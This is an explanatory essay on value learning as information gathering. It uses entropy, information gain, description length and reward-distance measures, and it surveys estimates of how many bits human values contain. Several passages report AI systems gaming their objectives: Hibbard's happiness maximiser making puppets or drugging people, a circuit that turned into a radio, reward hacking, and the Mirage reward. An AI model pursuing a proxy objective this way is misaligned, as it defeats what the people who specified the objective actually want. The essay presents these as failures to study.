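# Value learning as information gathering: how much information about human values is needed

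## What it means to treat value learning as information gathering

Value learning is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. It aims to build a system that works out from evidence what people value and acts on what it learns, rather than following goals a programmer specified in advance. In a talk called *The Big Picture of Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth described the central challenge of alignment as a whole as getting enough bits of information about human values to narrow a search space down to the solutions compatible with them. On this view, the challenge is much the same whether the system is a simple tool, an oracle that only answers questions, or one of many rival AIs, because people could build an enormous number of different systems, few of them would be acceptable, and telling them apart takes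 information.

### Why people do not write the objective down

An *objective* is a function that scores outcomes or behaviours, such as the reward function engineers use to train a system or the utility function in economics. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why trying to align a machine by writing down a good objective for it to maximise tends to go wrong. For example, the objective of finding a process that clears cancer cells from a human body without harming the patient doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects.

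Soares also discusses a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001: train a recogniser of happy faces, voices and gestures, then build a system that brings about as much recognised happiness as it can. Such a system would do best by producing vast numbers of cheap puppets that imitate happy people. Soares pictures the outcomes as points in a space with three axes, for the number of happy-looking figures, their size and their moral worth. In all of human experience nearly every such figure has been a person about two metres tall, so nobody thinks to mention size or worth. An objective that scores only the number leaves the other two free to go to any extreme that allows more figures. Patches do not help much. If the designers forbid puppets, drugging people comes next, and after that direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. (Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.)

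The puppets are a thought experiment, but small versions of the problem have occurred. Soares cites Bird and Layzell (2002), in which a genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillating circuit instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Reinforcement learning researchers call such behaviour reward hacking, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) compares it to King Midas, whose wish for gold killed the people he loved. These cases show that short objectives leave things out. Soares also relies, without argument, on Eliezer Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a failure along one dimension could destroy nearly all the value in an outcome.

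### Inferring an objective from evidence

Nobody can write a rule by hand that reliably recognises a cat in a video, but engineers can train a recogniser on examples. Soares considers the same approach for values. Dewey (2011) had already formalised the idea in *Learning What to Value*. His value learner is an agent that maximises a utility function it does not know at the start, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

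Such an agent begins with a *candidate set*, which contains the objectives it still considers possible and, where available, a probability for each. The *prior* is the set of probabilities before some piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the set after it. To calculate the posterior, the agent multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were true, then rescales the results to sum to one. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that this differs from learning facts because the agent is selecting the values it will come to have.

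*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two wants are equally likely at first and that Ben picks up the can he wants nine times in ten. After he takes the can, the probability that he wants anchovies is 90%. But if he has always complained about anchovies, and the prior probability is only one in fifty, the same act raises it to about 16%, so he probably took the can by mistake.

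Many kinds of behavior besides shopping can also be evidence of what people value. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats them as choices from a set of options by a person who tends to pick what scores higher on the intended objective. In its model, the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β × r(c)), where r(c) is the option's score and β is how reliably the person picks higher-scoring options. If two options are one point apart, a person with β = 1 picks the better one about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 picks it more than 99% of the time.

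A comparison makes both options explicit. A demonstration is a choice among all the routes the person could have shown. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it continue, which is evidence that whatever it was about to do scores badly. An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" is a choice among sentences, each of which stands for the behaviours that match it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot often has to guess what the options were, and that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

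In their example, a robot crosses a grid with a rug on it. Each possible objective assigns weights to staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. When a person prefers the route around the rug to the route across it, that comparison rules out the half of the possible weightings on which going on the rug is good. It gives no evidence about the weight on the goal, because both routes end there. A full demonstration rules out more, because the person could also have stopped short of the goal and did not.

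### Ten answers for 1,024 objectives

The unit for this kind of narrowing is the *bit*, the information that halves a set of equally likely candidates. If there are 1,024 equally likely candidate objectives, and a person answers yes/no questions about the right one without error, a question that divides the candidates evenly leaves 512, whatever the answer. A second even split leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. Ten bits are enough because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Twenty bits are enough for more than a million candidates, so even a vast search space can be manageable.

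The number of questions needed depends on which questions are asked. Someone who asks about each objective in turn will need about 512 questions on average, because each "no" removes only one candidate. The example also assumes that the right objective is on the list. If it isn't, ten answers will still narrow the list to one objective, but it will be a wrong one, and the bit count will be the same.

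Wentworth's version of the task requires only solutions compatible with human values, so more than one objective can remain. If 16 of the 1,024 objectives would be acceptable, six bits are enough to narrow the list to those 16, provided that the questions separate the acceptable objectives from the rest.

### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The size of the candidate set depends on what the learned values are for. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, drew the main distinction in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay for the website Arbital. Ambitious value learning looks for one objective good enough for a powerful system to maximise. With that objective, the system could keep pursuing a person's goals after that person's death. Narrow value learning looks for the preferences behind the task at hand, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing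 anyone, or wanting to fix a bug without adding new ones.

Rohin Shah made both notions more precise. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the goal as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour. The function must capture what people care about well enough for a more capable system to serve them better than they could serve themselves. Shah allows unlimited computing power and data, including observations of people given false memories and placed in simulated worlds. So even complete success would only define the right behaviour. A real system might act before it had finished learning, or meet circumstances in which the learned function no longer held.

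Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want within some domain. The domain may be as small as one person's taste in food or as large as that person's life goals. Imitation is the simplest form, but it limits the system to the level of the person it imitates. Learning from preferences over behaviour can go further, because people can often judge a performance they could not give.

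The ambitious version is so demanding because there are many outcomes on which people never show their values. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run from one. He calls this the value generalization problem. It gets worse as systems become more capable, because a program that picks the next song only needs to know which songs people like, while one with superhuman powers would need to be right about how people value catastrophes that have never happened.

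De Font-Reaulx answers that a person's values depend on one another. Miriam gets a flu shot because she wants to be vaccinated, and she wants that because she does not want the flu. In his formula, the value she places on being vaccinated equals the drop in her risk of flu multiplied by how much worse flu is for her than no flu. If she puts that difference at 100 points and the shot cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, being vaccinated is worth 6 points. A learner that models such links can infer one value from another, so a single answer gives it information about many outcomes. If he is right, there are far fewer candidates than the list of possible outcomes would suggest, though his argument does not quantify the reduction.

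Christiano thinks the narrow approach can do more than it first appears to. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they use and to better understand what they want. A system could learn these preferences and pursue them with all its ingenuity, asking for more data as conditions change. He concedes that perhaps only the ambitious approach can solve the ultimate problem, because a clever enough machine will make long-term plans that no human would have thought of.

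### Objectives, policies and programs

A *policy* is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation. Shah distinguishes ambitious value learning, which concerns an objective, from narrow value learning, which concerns behaviour. A candidate set may therefore contain objectives or policies. It may also contain programs, such as the possible settings of a neural network's weights. Evidence that narrows one of these sets need not narrow another.

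An observer who can predict a chess player's every move has narrowed the candidate policies to one, but may still not know the player's objective. If the player always loses, they could be trying to win and playing very badly, or trying to lose and playing very well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that, in general, even a fully known policy does not split uniquely into an objective and a way of planning for it. Conversely, a programmer can know that a chess engine's whole objective is to win and still have no idea of the best move.

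Soares retells an old machine-learning parable about a classifier trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographers took the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and the pictures with tanks on a cloudy day. The classifier did very well, even on pictures held back from training, but failed on new ones because it had learned to detect brightness. A tank detector and a brightness detector would classify every picture from those two days the same way, so any number of extra pictures taken under the same conditions would not have distinguished them.

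### What the information is about

Much of the evidence in current practice comes from comparisons in which developers show a rater two responses from a language model to the same prompt, record which one the rater prefers, and adjust the model accordingly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither define nor describe "values", while 82% use preferences as a proxy for them. The sample leans toward preference-based work because the search started from four influential papers on assistants and human feedback and collected work that cites them. The annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values.

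The finding still matters for counting bits of information about human values. A record of which response a rater picked gives information about human values only under some assumption that connects the choice to those values. In some of the papers the rater is a language model, and its verdicts can't add any information about people that the model didn't already hold. Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*. He says the most important barrier to alignment is that human values apply to things in people's own models of the world. A friend's happiness is one such thing, and no sensor measures it directly.

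His claim about bits raises three questions. The first is how much information about human values alignment needs, which Wentworth has tried to estimate roughly. The second is whether anyone can get that much from behaviour, direct answers or what a trained model has already absorbed. The third is what else a system needs before the information can guide its actions. These needs include evidence that bears on values at all, a rule for acting while several candidate objectives remain, and a way to make the system pursue the objective that the evidence identifies. Critics of the framing consider the third question the hard one, since finding out what people want and getting a machine to pursue it are different problems.

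## How the narrowing of candidate values is measured

Ten questions could find one objective among 1,024 because every candidate was equally likely, every answer was correct and every question split the list evenly. Without those conditions there are several ways to count the bits, and they can give different totals for the same answer. Statisticians, too, do not seem to agree on what qualifies as a measure of the information in an experiment, as Ginebra (2007) remarks in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*.

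An invented example shows where the measures differ. A learner has to find out how a shopper ranks apples, bananas and a sum of money. If she is never indifferent between two of them, there are six possible rankings.

### Counting what is left

By the simplest measure, evidence that cuts the number of candidates from N to n gives log₂(N/n) bits. Kolmogorov (1968) called this the combinatorial approach in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* and stressed that it assumes nothing about probabilities. Singling out one of the six orders takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits. When the shopper says that she prefers apples to bananas, the learner gains log₂(6/3) = 1 bit, because three orders remain: apples > bananas > money, apples > money > bananas, and money > apples > bananas.

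The learner next asks whether she prefers apples to money. A "yes" leaves two orders and gives log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits. A "no" leaves one and gives log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

This count fails once answers can be wrong. If the shopper misspeaks one time in ten, her first answer rules out none of the six orders, so the log ratio is zero, although the learner now has good reason to favour three of them. The result also depends on which candidates are listed. Kolmogorov remarked that a count of all the forms of life that have ever existed would put the hereditary information of a cockroach below 100 bits, which he thought ridiculously low. That many bits can identify the cockroach in a list of species, but specifying how to build a cockroach takes far more.

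### Entropy

Entropy brings in the probabilities. If V stands for the shopper's values and p(v) is the probability of candidate v, the entropy is

H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v).

With six equally likely orders, the entropy is 2.585 bits, the same as the log of the count. If the learner gives one order a probability of 50% and each of the others 10%, the entropy is 2.16 bits, because the learner can now make a good guess. Entropy can also be used when the shopper might misspeak. After she says "apples over bananas", three orders have a probability of 30% each and three have 3.3% each. This lowers the entropy from 2.585 to 2.05 bits, so her answer provided 0.53 bits of information.

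The two measures can differ widely in practice. For Russian text, Kolmogorov cites a count of everything that can be written with a standard dictionary and correct grammar, which gives about 1.9 bits per character. When people at Moscow State University guessed how literary texts would continue, the results gave an upper limit of between 0.9 and 1.4 bits. The count gives every grammatical string of words equal weight, even though nobody would write most of them.

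*Generalized information theory meets human cognition* (Crupi and Cevolani, 2018) describes Shannon's entropy, the formula above, as the most widely used measure of uncertainty in cognitive science and medical decision making. Among the alternatives it lists is Hartley's measure, which is the same as the log of the count. Low entropy does not show that a learner is accurate, since a learner that is certain of the wrong order has an entropy of zero.

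### Information gain, expected and actual

The statistician Dennis Lindley turned entropy into a measure of what an experiment teaches. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956), he starts from a prior over the unknown quantity. The gain from one result d is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, H(V) − H(V | d). Before the experiment nobody knows which result will come, so the planner averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability:

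expected gain = H(V) − Σ p(d) H(V | d).

For the question about apples and money, the average is 2/3 × 0.585 + 1/3 × 1.585 = 0.918 bits. The expected gain is the same quantity as the mutual information between the values V and the data D, which information theorists write as

I(V; D) = Σ p(v, d) log₂ [p(v, d) / (p(v) p(d))].

Mutual information is never negative, but the gain from a single answer can be. Lindley recognized that a surprising result can leave an experimenter less sure than before. Todd Gureckis later told a colleague that information gain could not be negative, contradicting a table in one of his own papers. *A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) attributes the confusion to terminology, since information theorists use "information gain" for the average and cognitive scientists often use it for one result.

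Suppose the learner starts out confident. It gives a probability of 90% to the order money, apples, bananas, and 2% to each of the other five orders, so its entropy is only 0.70 bits. It asks the shopper whether she prefers apples to money, and she always answers correctly.

| Her answer | Probability the learner gives it | Entropy afterwards | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
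| Money over apples | 94% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Apples over money | 6% | 1.58 | −0.88 | 4.06 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If she prefers apples, the order the learner rated most probable is wrong. Three orders it had rated unlikely remain, and they are now equally probable. The learner's entropy more than doubles, although it has learned a great deal.

The last column captures what it learned. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior measures how far the probabilities have moved:

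D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ p(v | d) log₂ [p(v | d) / p(v)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's updated beliefs from its earlier ones is never negative, and it is large when the evidence favours candidates that the learner had thought unlikely. For a single answer, it can differ widely from the fall in entropy. Averaged over the answers the learner expects, both equal the mutual information, which is 0.33 bits in this example.

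That average uses the learner's own forecast of the answers. If half of all shoppers in fact prefer apples to money, asking them will raise this learner's entropy by 0.24 bits on average. Gureckis describes simulations by Fred Callaway in which the prior was so far off that every observation was surprising, and the gain was negative even over many samples. The candidate set can be wrong as well as the probabilities. According to *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, which concerns machines that choose their own training data, the main weakness of such measures may be that they all assume a correct set of hypotheses. A large KL divergence also doesn't mean that the learner has moved towards the truth, since it would have recorded the same 4.06 bits if it had misheard "money" as "apples".

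### A bit that is worth nothing

Two "yes" answers give the learner 1.585 of the 2.585 bits needed to identify one of six equally likely orders. The remaining bit is whether the shopper ranks bananas above money. If the learner only has to buy her one good, it doesn't need that bit, because apples come first either way.

The expected gain about the full order doesn't show how much a question reveals about her favourite. Suppose that after "apples over bananas" the learner had asked about bananas and money instead of apples and money. Bananas beat money in one of the three remaining orders, so the expected gain is again 0.918 bits. But two times in three she will prefer money to bananas, which leaves apples and money equally likely to be her favourite. If we count only information about her top choice, the question about apples and money gives 0.918 bits, and the question about bananas and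 money gives about 0.25.

The gap exists because Lindley designed his measure for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than at a decision. Statisticians have a separate measure for information about future observations. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) calls it predictive information. Neither is the same as the value of information, which is how much the information improves a decision.

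### Objectives with real-valued weights

Many objectives are weighted sums of an outcome's features, such as comfort and cost, rather than rankings of a few goods. Each weight can be any real number. Suppose one weight lies between 0 and 1. An error-free answer to "Is it above one half?" gives one bit and halves the interval. Ten answers that each halve the interval leave it about a thousandth wide, and no finite number of them narrows it to a single point. A continuous weight therefore has infinite entropy, in the sense that specifying it exactly takes infinitely many bits.

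*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) builds this into a model of alignment in which an AI agent chooses among several options. For each option, a person has a preference between 0 and 1, which is the probability that they answer "yes" when the agent asks about it. If every value of that preference is equally likely at first, the mutual information between the preference and the first answer is only about 0.28 bits. The agent never finishes learning the preferences, because they contain infinitely many bits and each answer provides finitely many. Jeon and Van Roy consider this a strength of the model, because they find it preposterous to assume that an agent could fully identify its environment in a finite time.

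Measurement can still be useful when entropy is infinite. Kolmogorov noted that the mutual information between two continuous quantities is often finite. He compared this to a map, which gives a good deal of information about a region even though the fine structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to the fine structure of the ground.

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with how much information is needed to specify a quantity within a tolerated error rather than exactly. It uses a chosen function to measure the error, or distortion, of using an approximation V̂ in place of the true V. The rate R(D) is the smallest mutual information I(V; V̂) that keeps the average error at or below D. For most continuous quantities, R(D) is finite whenever D is above zero and grows without limit as D approaches zero.

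A cruder version of the idea counts how many values of the weight need to be told apart. If an error of 0.05 is acceptable, ten values (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95) are enough, since every possible weight lies within 0.05 of one of them. Identifying the right value takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Halving the acceptable error doubles the number of values and adds one bit. An objective with 100 independent weights would take 332 bits for an error of 0.05 in each weight and 432 bits for an error of 0.025.

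The *covering number* is the smallest number of stand-ins needed for every candidate to be within the tolerance of at least one. Its logarithm is the number of bits that suffice. The *packing number* is the largest number of candidates in the set that can all be more than a chosen distance from each other. For example, ten weights between 0 and 1 can be spaced more than 0.1 apart. No stand-in can be within 0.05 of two of them, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires at least ten stand-ins. The covering number can be hard to find for more complicated sets, but a packing at twice the tolerance gives a lower limit on it.

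Both numbers concern the worst case and weight every candidate equally, whereas the rate uses probabilities and an average error. All three depend on what counts as an error. In the three-goods example, if only a wrong top choice counts as an error, three stand-ins cover the six orders, and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits are enough. Two "yes" answers supply that amount.

### Description length

Entropy needs a probability for every candidate, and sometimes nobody has a sensible one to offer. Kolmogorov asked what it could mean to say how much information *War and Peace* contains. One would have to place it in a set of possible novels and give each a probability. He proposed measuring the object by itself. Its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it:

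K(y) = min { length(P) : P outputs y }.

Description length can differ greatly from entropy. A weight of exactly 1/3 has endless binary digits, and under a continuous prior no finite number of answers would single it out, yet a very short program can print as many of those digits as needed. Most real numbers have no such program, because there are more real numbers than programs. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) discusses how far the two theories share a purpose and where they differ fundamentally. But Kolmogorov pointed out that if a short program can specify a very large set of N members, almost every member has a description length close to log₂ N. So a candidate picked at random from a huge but simply defined set of objectives would almost certainly take about as many bits to write down as to single out by questions, though an objective with a pattern could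 take far fewer bits to write down.

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov proved that there are languages in which an object's shortest program is longer than its shortest program in any other given language by at most a constant that is the same for every object. He guessed that lengths in reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That difference hardly matters for *War and Peace*, but it makes the description length of something as small as the shopper's ranking meaningless, since one can design a language in which a single symbol prints "apples, bananas, money".

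Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the length of programs that make a language model do a task well. They chose Python with all its libraries as the reference machine, so thousands of lines of library code did not count towards a program's length. They were interested in conditional description length, the length that remains when the program may use a trained model.

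Nobody can compute a description length in general, because no procedure can check every shorter program and establish that none of them would ever produce the object. Any program that produces the object gives an upper limit, but a shorter one may exist. Kolmogorov also saw a disadvantage in his measure's omission of running time. Some objects have very short programs that would take an absurdly long time to finish. A short program that defined human values but took that long to run would be of little use to a system that had to act on them.

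An algorithmic measure of complexity can also include the tolerated error. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe an algorithmic version of rate-distortion theory, in which the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program whose output comes close enough to it. They extend this from a single output to a task, so the complexity of solving school mathematics problems with 90% accuracy is the length of the shortest program that scores at least 90%. This definition suits human values better than one that requires an exact match, provided that someone can say what "close enough" means for an objective.

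### Comparing objectives by the behaviour they lead to

Comparing two objectives by subtracting their numbers can be badly misleading. Suppose one objective scores apples, bananas and money at 3, 2 and 1, and another at 300, 200 and 100. The numbers are far apart, but a system would make the same choices with either. Scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 are very close to −0.03, −0.02 and −0.01, yet the second set reverses every preference. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make this point about reward functions in general. A learner could therefore know every score to within a small error and still get every preference backwards.

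*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy, a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It applies to rewards that score each step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. Multiplying such a reward by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which gives every state a number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount on later rewards. The system gains a bonus on reaching a favoured state and loses it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel out in the long run.

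EPIC removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any bonus attached to a state appears once in the original reward and once, with the opposite sign, in the averages, so it cancels. The next step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, and 1 for exact opposites.

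Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ) times the distance. Regret is how much true reward a system loses by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true reward. ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is larger the more the sample under-represents steps that the two policies would take.

The EPIC distance between two rewards depends heavily on which steps are sampled. One test used a reward called Mirage in a simulated maze. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. The distance between the two was below 0.001 when the steps were sampled from an expert, who never goes near the spot, 0.017 when they came from random wandering, and 0.397 with a mixture of both. A system trained on Mirage had an average return of about −30, against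 −5 for one trained on the true reward. A learner whose evidence all came from competent people would have had almost no warning of this failure.

The distance also captures differences that a test of behaviour would miss. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a system that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system correctly chooses A when it is available, but otherwise chooses C, which the user likes least. Likewise, the shopper's missing bit doesn't affect the purchase while the shop has apples, but determines it when they run out.

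A large EPIC distance does not always mean a large loss, because in a world where actions have no effect, every policy does equally well whatever the reward. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret across all environments. Skalse and colleagues get such a guarantee by fixing the environment. Their STARC distances (for STAndardised Reward Comparison) use the probabilities that actions lead from one state to another. They remove potential shaping and any shifting of reward among the possible results of an action that leaves its expected reward the same. They then rescale each reward to a standard size and measure the distance between the rescaled rewards.

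A STARC distance of zero means that the two objectives rank all policies in the same order, including the bad ones. For larger distances Skalse and colleagues prove limits on both sides. If J(π) is a policy's expected total reward by the true objective, and the learned objective rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d,

where d is the distance and U is a constant. There is also some pair of policies for which the loss is at least a smaller constant L times the same product. So a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

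In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, another earlier distance that uses the environment's dynamics. This is a moderate advantage. The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was about 0.9, although the true distance was 0. The estimates for four altered rewards were still in the expected order.

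A distance of this sort could define "close enough". If it were used to set the tolerated error, a covering number would count the bits needed to keep the loss in behaviour small in a given environment, rather than the bits needed to fix the weights. But measuring a learned objective's distance from the true one requires the true one, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing objectives learned by different methods or from different data and giving more credence to those that cluster together, though objectives learned by methods that share a mistake would also cluster.

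## Estimates of how much information human values contain

Specifying human values to within a given tolerance for error takes a finite number of bits, but nobody has measured how many. Some argue that the number must be large, and rough estimates of the part people are born with are surprisingly small.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that cannot learn more by observing humans after its designers finish building it. He argues that human values have a long description length, meaning that this AI would do acceptably good things only if its objective contained a large amount of data.

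Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures value for their own sake, including health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. He argues against shortening the list by treating one value as only a means to another, such as freedom as a means to happiness, because happiness can be produced in other ways. A very powerful system that maximized only happiness could do it without freedom, by filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness. Anyone who thinks that outcome is bad values something besides happiness.

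Yudkowsky contrasts human values with reasoning about facts, where a few rules, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on evidence, work for many problems. Natural selection shaped humans to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, yet they later discovered general relativity. He thinks values have no such simple core, so a system that handles several moral problems well may still fail on the next one.

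Yudkowsky also argues, much as Kolmogorov did, that almost nothing picked at random has a short description. Fewer than one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes, since saving ten bytes means saving 80 bits. But evolution and upbringing shaped human values, so they were not picked at random. The failed attempts to reduce values to one principle are better evidence that they have no short description. Yudkowsky mentions Jeremy Bentham's reduction to pleasure and Jürgen Schmidhuber's reduction to the compression of sensory information.

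Yudkowsky uses 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, only as an illustration and doesn't estimate how many bits human values contain. He claims that nobody could encode Frankena's list in one page of Python. A page holds perhaps 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits each, which suggests a rough lower bound on the amount he has in mind.

Yudkowsky allows for one kind of exception to his thesis. A tiny program might pick out human values by re-running evolution until it produced a species much like humanity. The program would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. His thesis therefore covers only descriptions that are both practical and acceptable to use.

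### The genome as an upper limit

People's values come from what they inherit and what they experience. The inherited part has to fit in the human genome, which has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each base pair is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits, and the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. This is a loose upper limit on the inherited part, because most of the genome is not about the brain.

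In his talk on the big picture of alignment, Wentworth roughly estimates how much information about human values an AI's designers need to supply. He first separates human values from their *generators*, the inborn machinery that takes in data about the world and produces values. An AI can get data about the world too, so its designers only need to supply the generators. He then sets aside genes that concern only biology, such as those humans share with plants. He estimates that the rest amounts to at most tens or hundreds of items, each about as complex as a rough face detector.

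A "rough face detector" is an imprecise unit. If one detector took 10,000 bits (an invented figure), a hundred would take a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is about 1/6,000 of the genome.

This can look like a contradiction of Yudkowsky's thesis, but it isn't. Suppose that an inborn rule makes children grow fond of the faces they see most often in their first years. The rule is short, while a description of all the people one adult loves is long, and nobody could work it out from the rule alone. With a full record of that adult's childhood, the rule would be enough. If K is description length and c is a small constant for joining programs together, then, leaving aside chance events in development,

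K(values) ≤ K(generators) + K(experience) + c

K(values | experience) ≤ K(generators) + c.

Yudkowsky's thesis is about K(values), the length of the shortest description of human values, because his imagined AI can't observe humans. Wentworth estimates K(values | experience), the length of the shortest description of those values given experience, which can be small even when K(values) is enormous.

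Wentworth concludes that an AI with the right generators, and data similar to what people form their values from, should be able to reconstruct human values to within the usual variation among people who grow up in similar surroundings. He claims this only in principle, since nobody has identified the generators.

### Bodies and cultures

The weakest step in the estimate is excluding the genes for "mere biology". The thyroid gland isn't part of the brain, but thyroid disorders affect people's moods and therefore the values they express. People would probably have different values if they saw ultraviolet light, felt no pain in their skin or went through adolescence in two days. So some of the genes that build the rest of the body belong among the generators. Counting them raises the estimate, but not above the 775 megabytes of the whole genome. Some of the extra information may be easy to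 supply, because an AI can read about the thyroid in a medical textbook.

Stone Age people had much the same genes as people today, but they did not have modern values. A person who grew up without any culture might not even think as other people do. Wentworth finds it plausible that many values are cultural, and he counts culture as part of the environment. Culture therefore adds nothing to the generators, but it adds a great deal to the data a system would need. Someone would also have to choose which culture's data to use, since data from different cultures would lead to different values, and the size of the generators doesn't determine which to choose.

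### What genes can specify directly

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has a separate reason for thinking that the inborn part is simple. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. Each brain has to learn a concept such as death for itself, so the neurons that represent death will probably not be in a predictable place. Signals from the eye do arrive at a predictable place, so genes could specify a circuit that detects cute faces and triggers a reward.

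Turner infers that genes can't directly specify reactions to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or another person's higher status, so simpler inborn mechanisms must produce these reactions indirectly, through learning.

One possible way around this is for concepts to settle in predictable places relative to one another. Turner replies that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in the usual place would fail in them, so such a circuit can't explain why they care about other people. He first put the chance that evolution had found some other workaround below 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

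Some readers thought he underestimated evolution. Organisms had complicated systems for regulating their bodies and finding food long before they had complex brains. Genes can tie motivation to signals from those systems, such as hunger, and the brain can then learn which things satisfy these needs. Another suggestion is *proxy matching*, in which a crude inborn circuit picks out roughly the right target early in life and a learned circuit gradually takes over. In imprinting, the standard example, a crude detector is enough for a young bird to attach itself to its mother, though it may attach itself to something else that triggers the detector.

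Neither mechanism requires genes to contain a full description of what the animal comes to value, so both are compatible with small generators. But the first implies that the body's older control systems help generate values, which is another reason to include more than the genes for the brain in the count.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes the inborn part in more detail in the third post of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised in 2026). In his account, more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, is a Learning Subsystem that learns from scratch. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which contains inborn rules and sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes compares these rules to the parts of a company's software that carry out requirements such as which tax form to attach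 in which state. One rule might be that when an animal is underfed, it should feel hungry, get a reward for finding food, and become less fertile and less sensitive to pain.

A 2026 article, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, attributes to Byrnes an estimate of thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) for the steering system. Using invented numbers, 5,000 lines of 40 characters each would take 1.6 million bits, or 200 kilobytes.

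The line count could be too low or too high. One of Byrnes's example rules has the brain react badly when the senses suggest that the person is leaning over a precipice. The rule is one line of pseudocode, but a working precipice detector would take many more. The count could be too high because the steering system also handles vomiting and goosebumps, which have little to do with what people value.

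Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes an idea similar to his, its author's 2016 proposal that evolution built many highly specific cost functions into the brain. A cost function measures how badly a learner is doing, and different ones might train different parts of the cortex. If this is right, the generators are a long list of separate items rather than one general reward rule, so finding a few would not reveal the others.

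A short list can also be hard to find. Byrnes thinks that the circuits behind altruism may be very messy, and that nobody yet knows how they work. He also doubts that a system would acquire altruistic drives just by being intelligent, since high-functioning sociopaths can answer questions about ethics correctly without being motivated by ethics.

### The low-dimensional bottleneck

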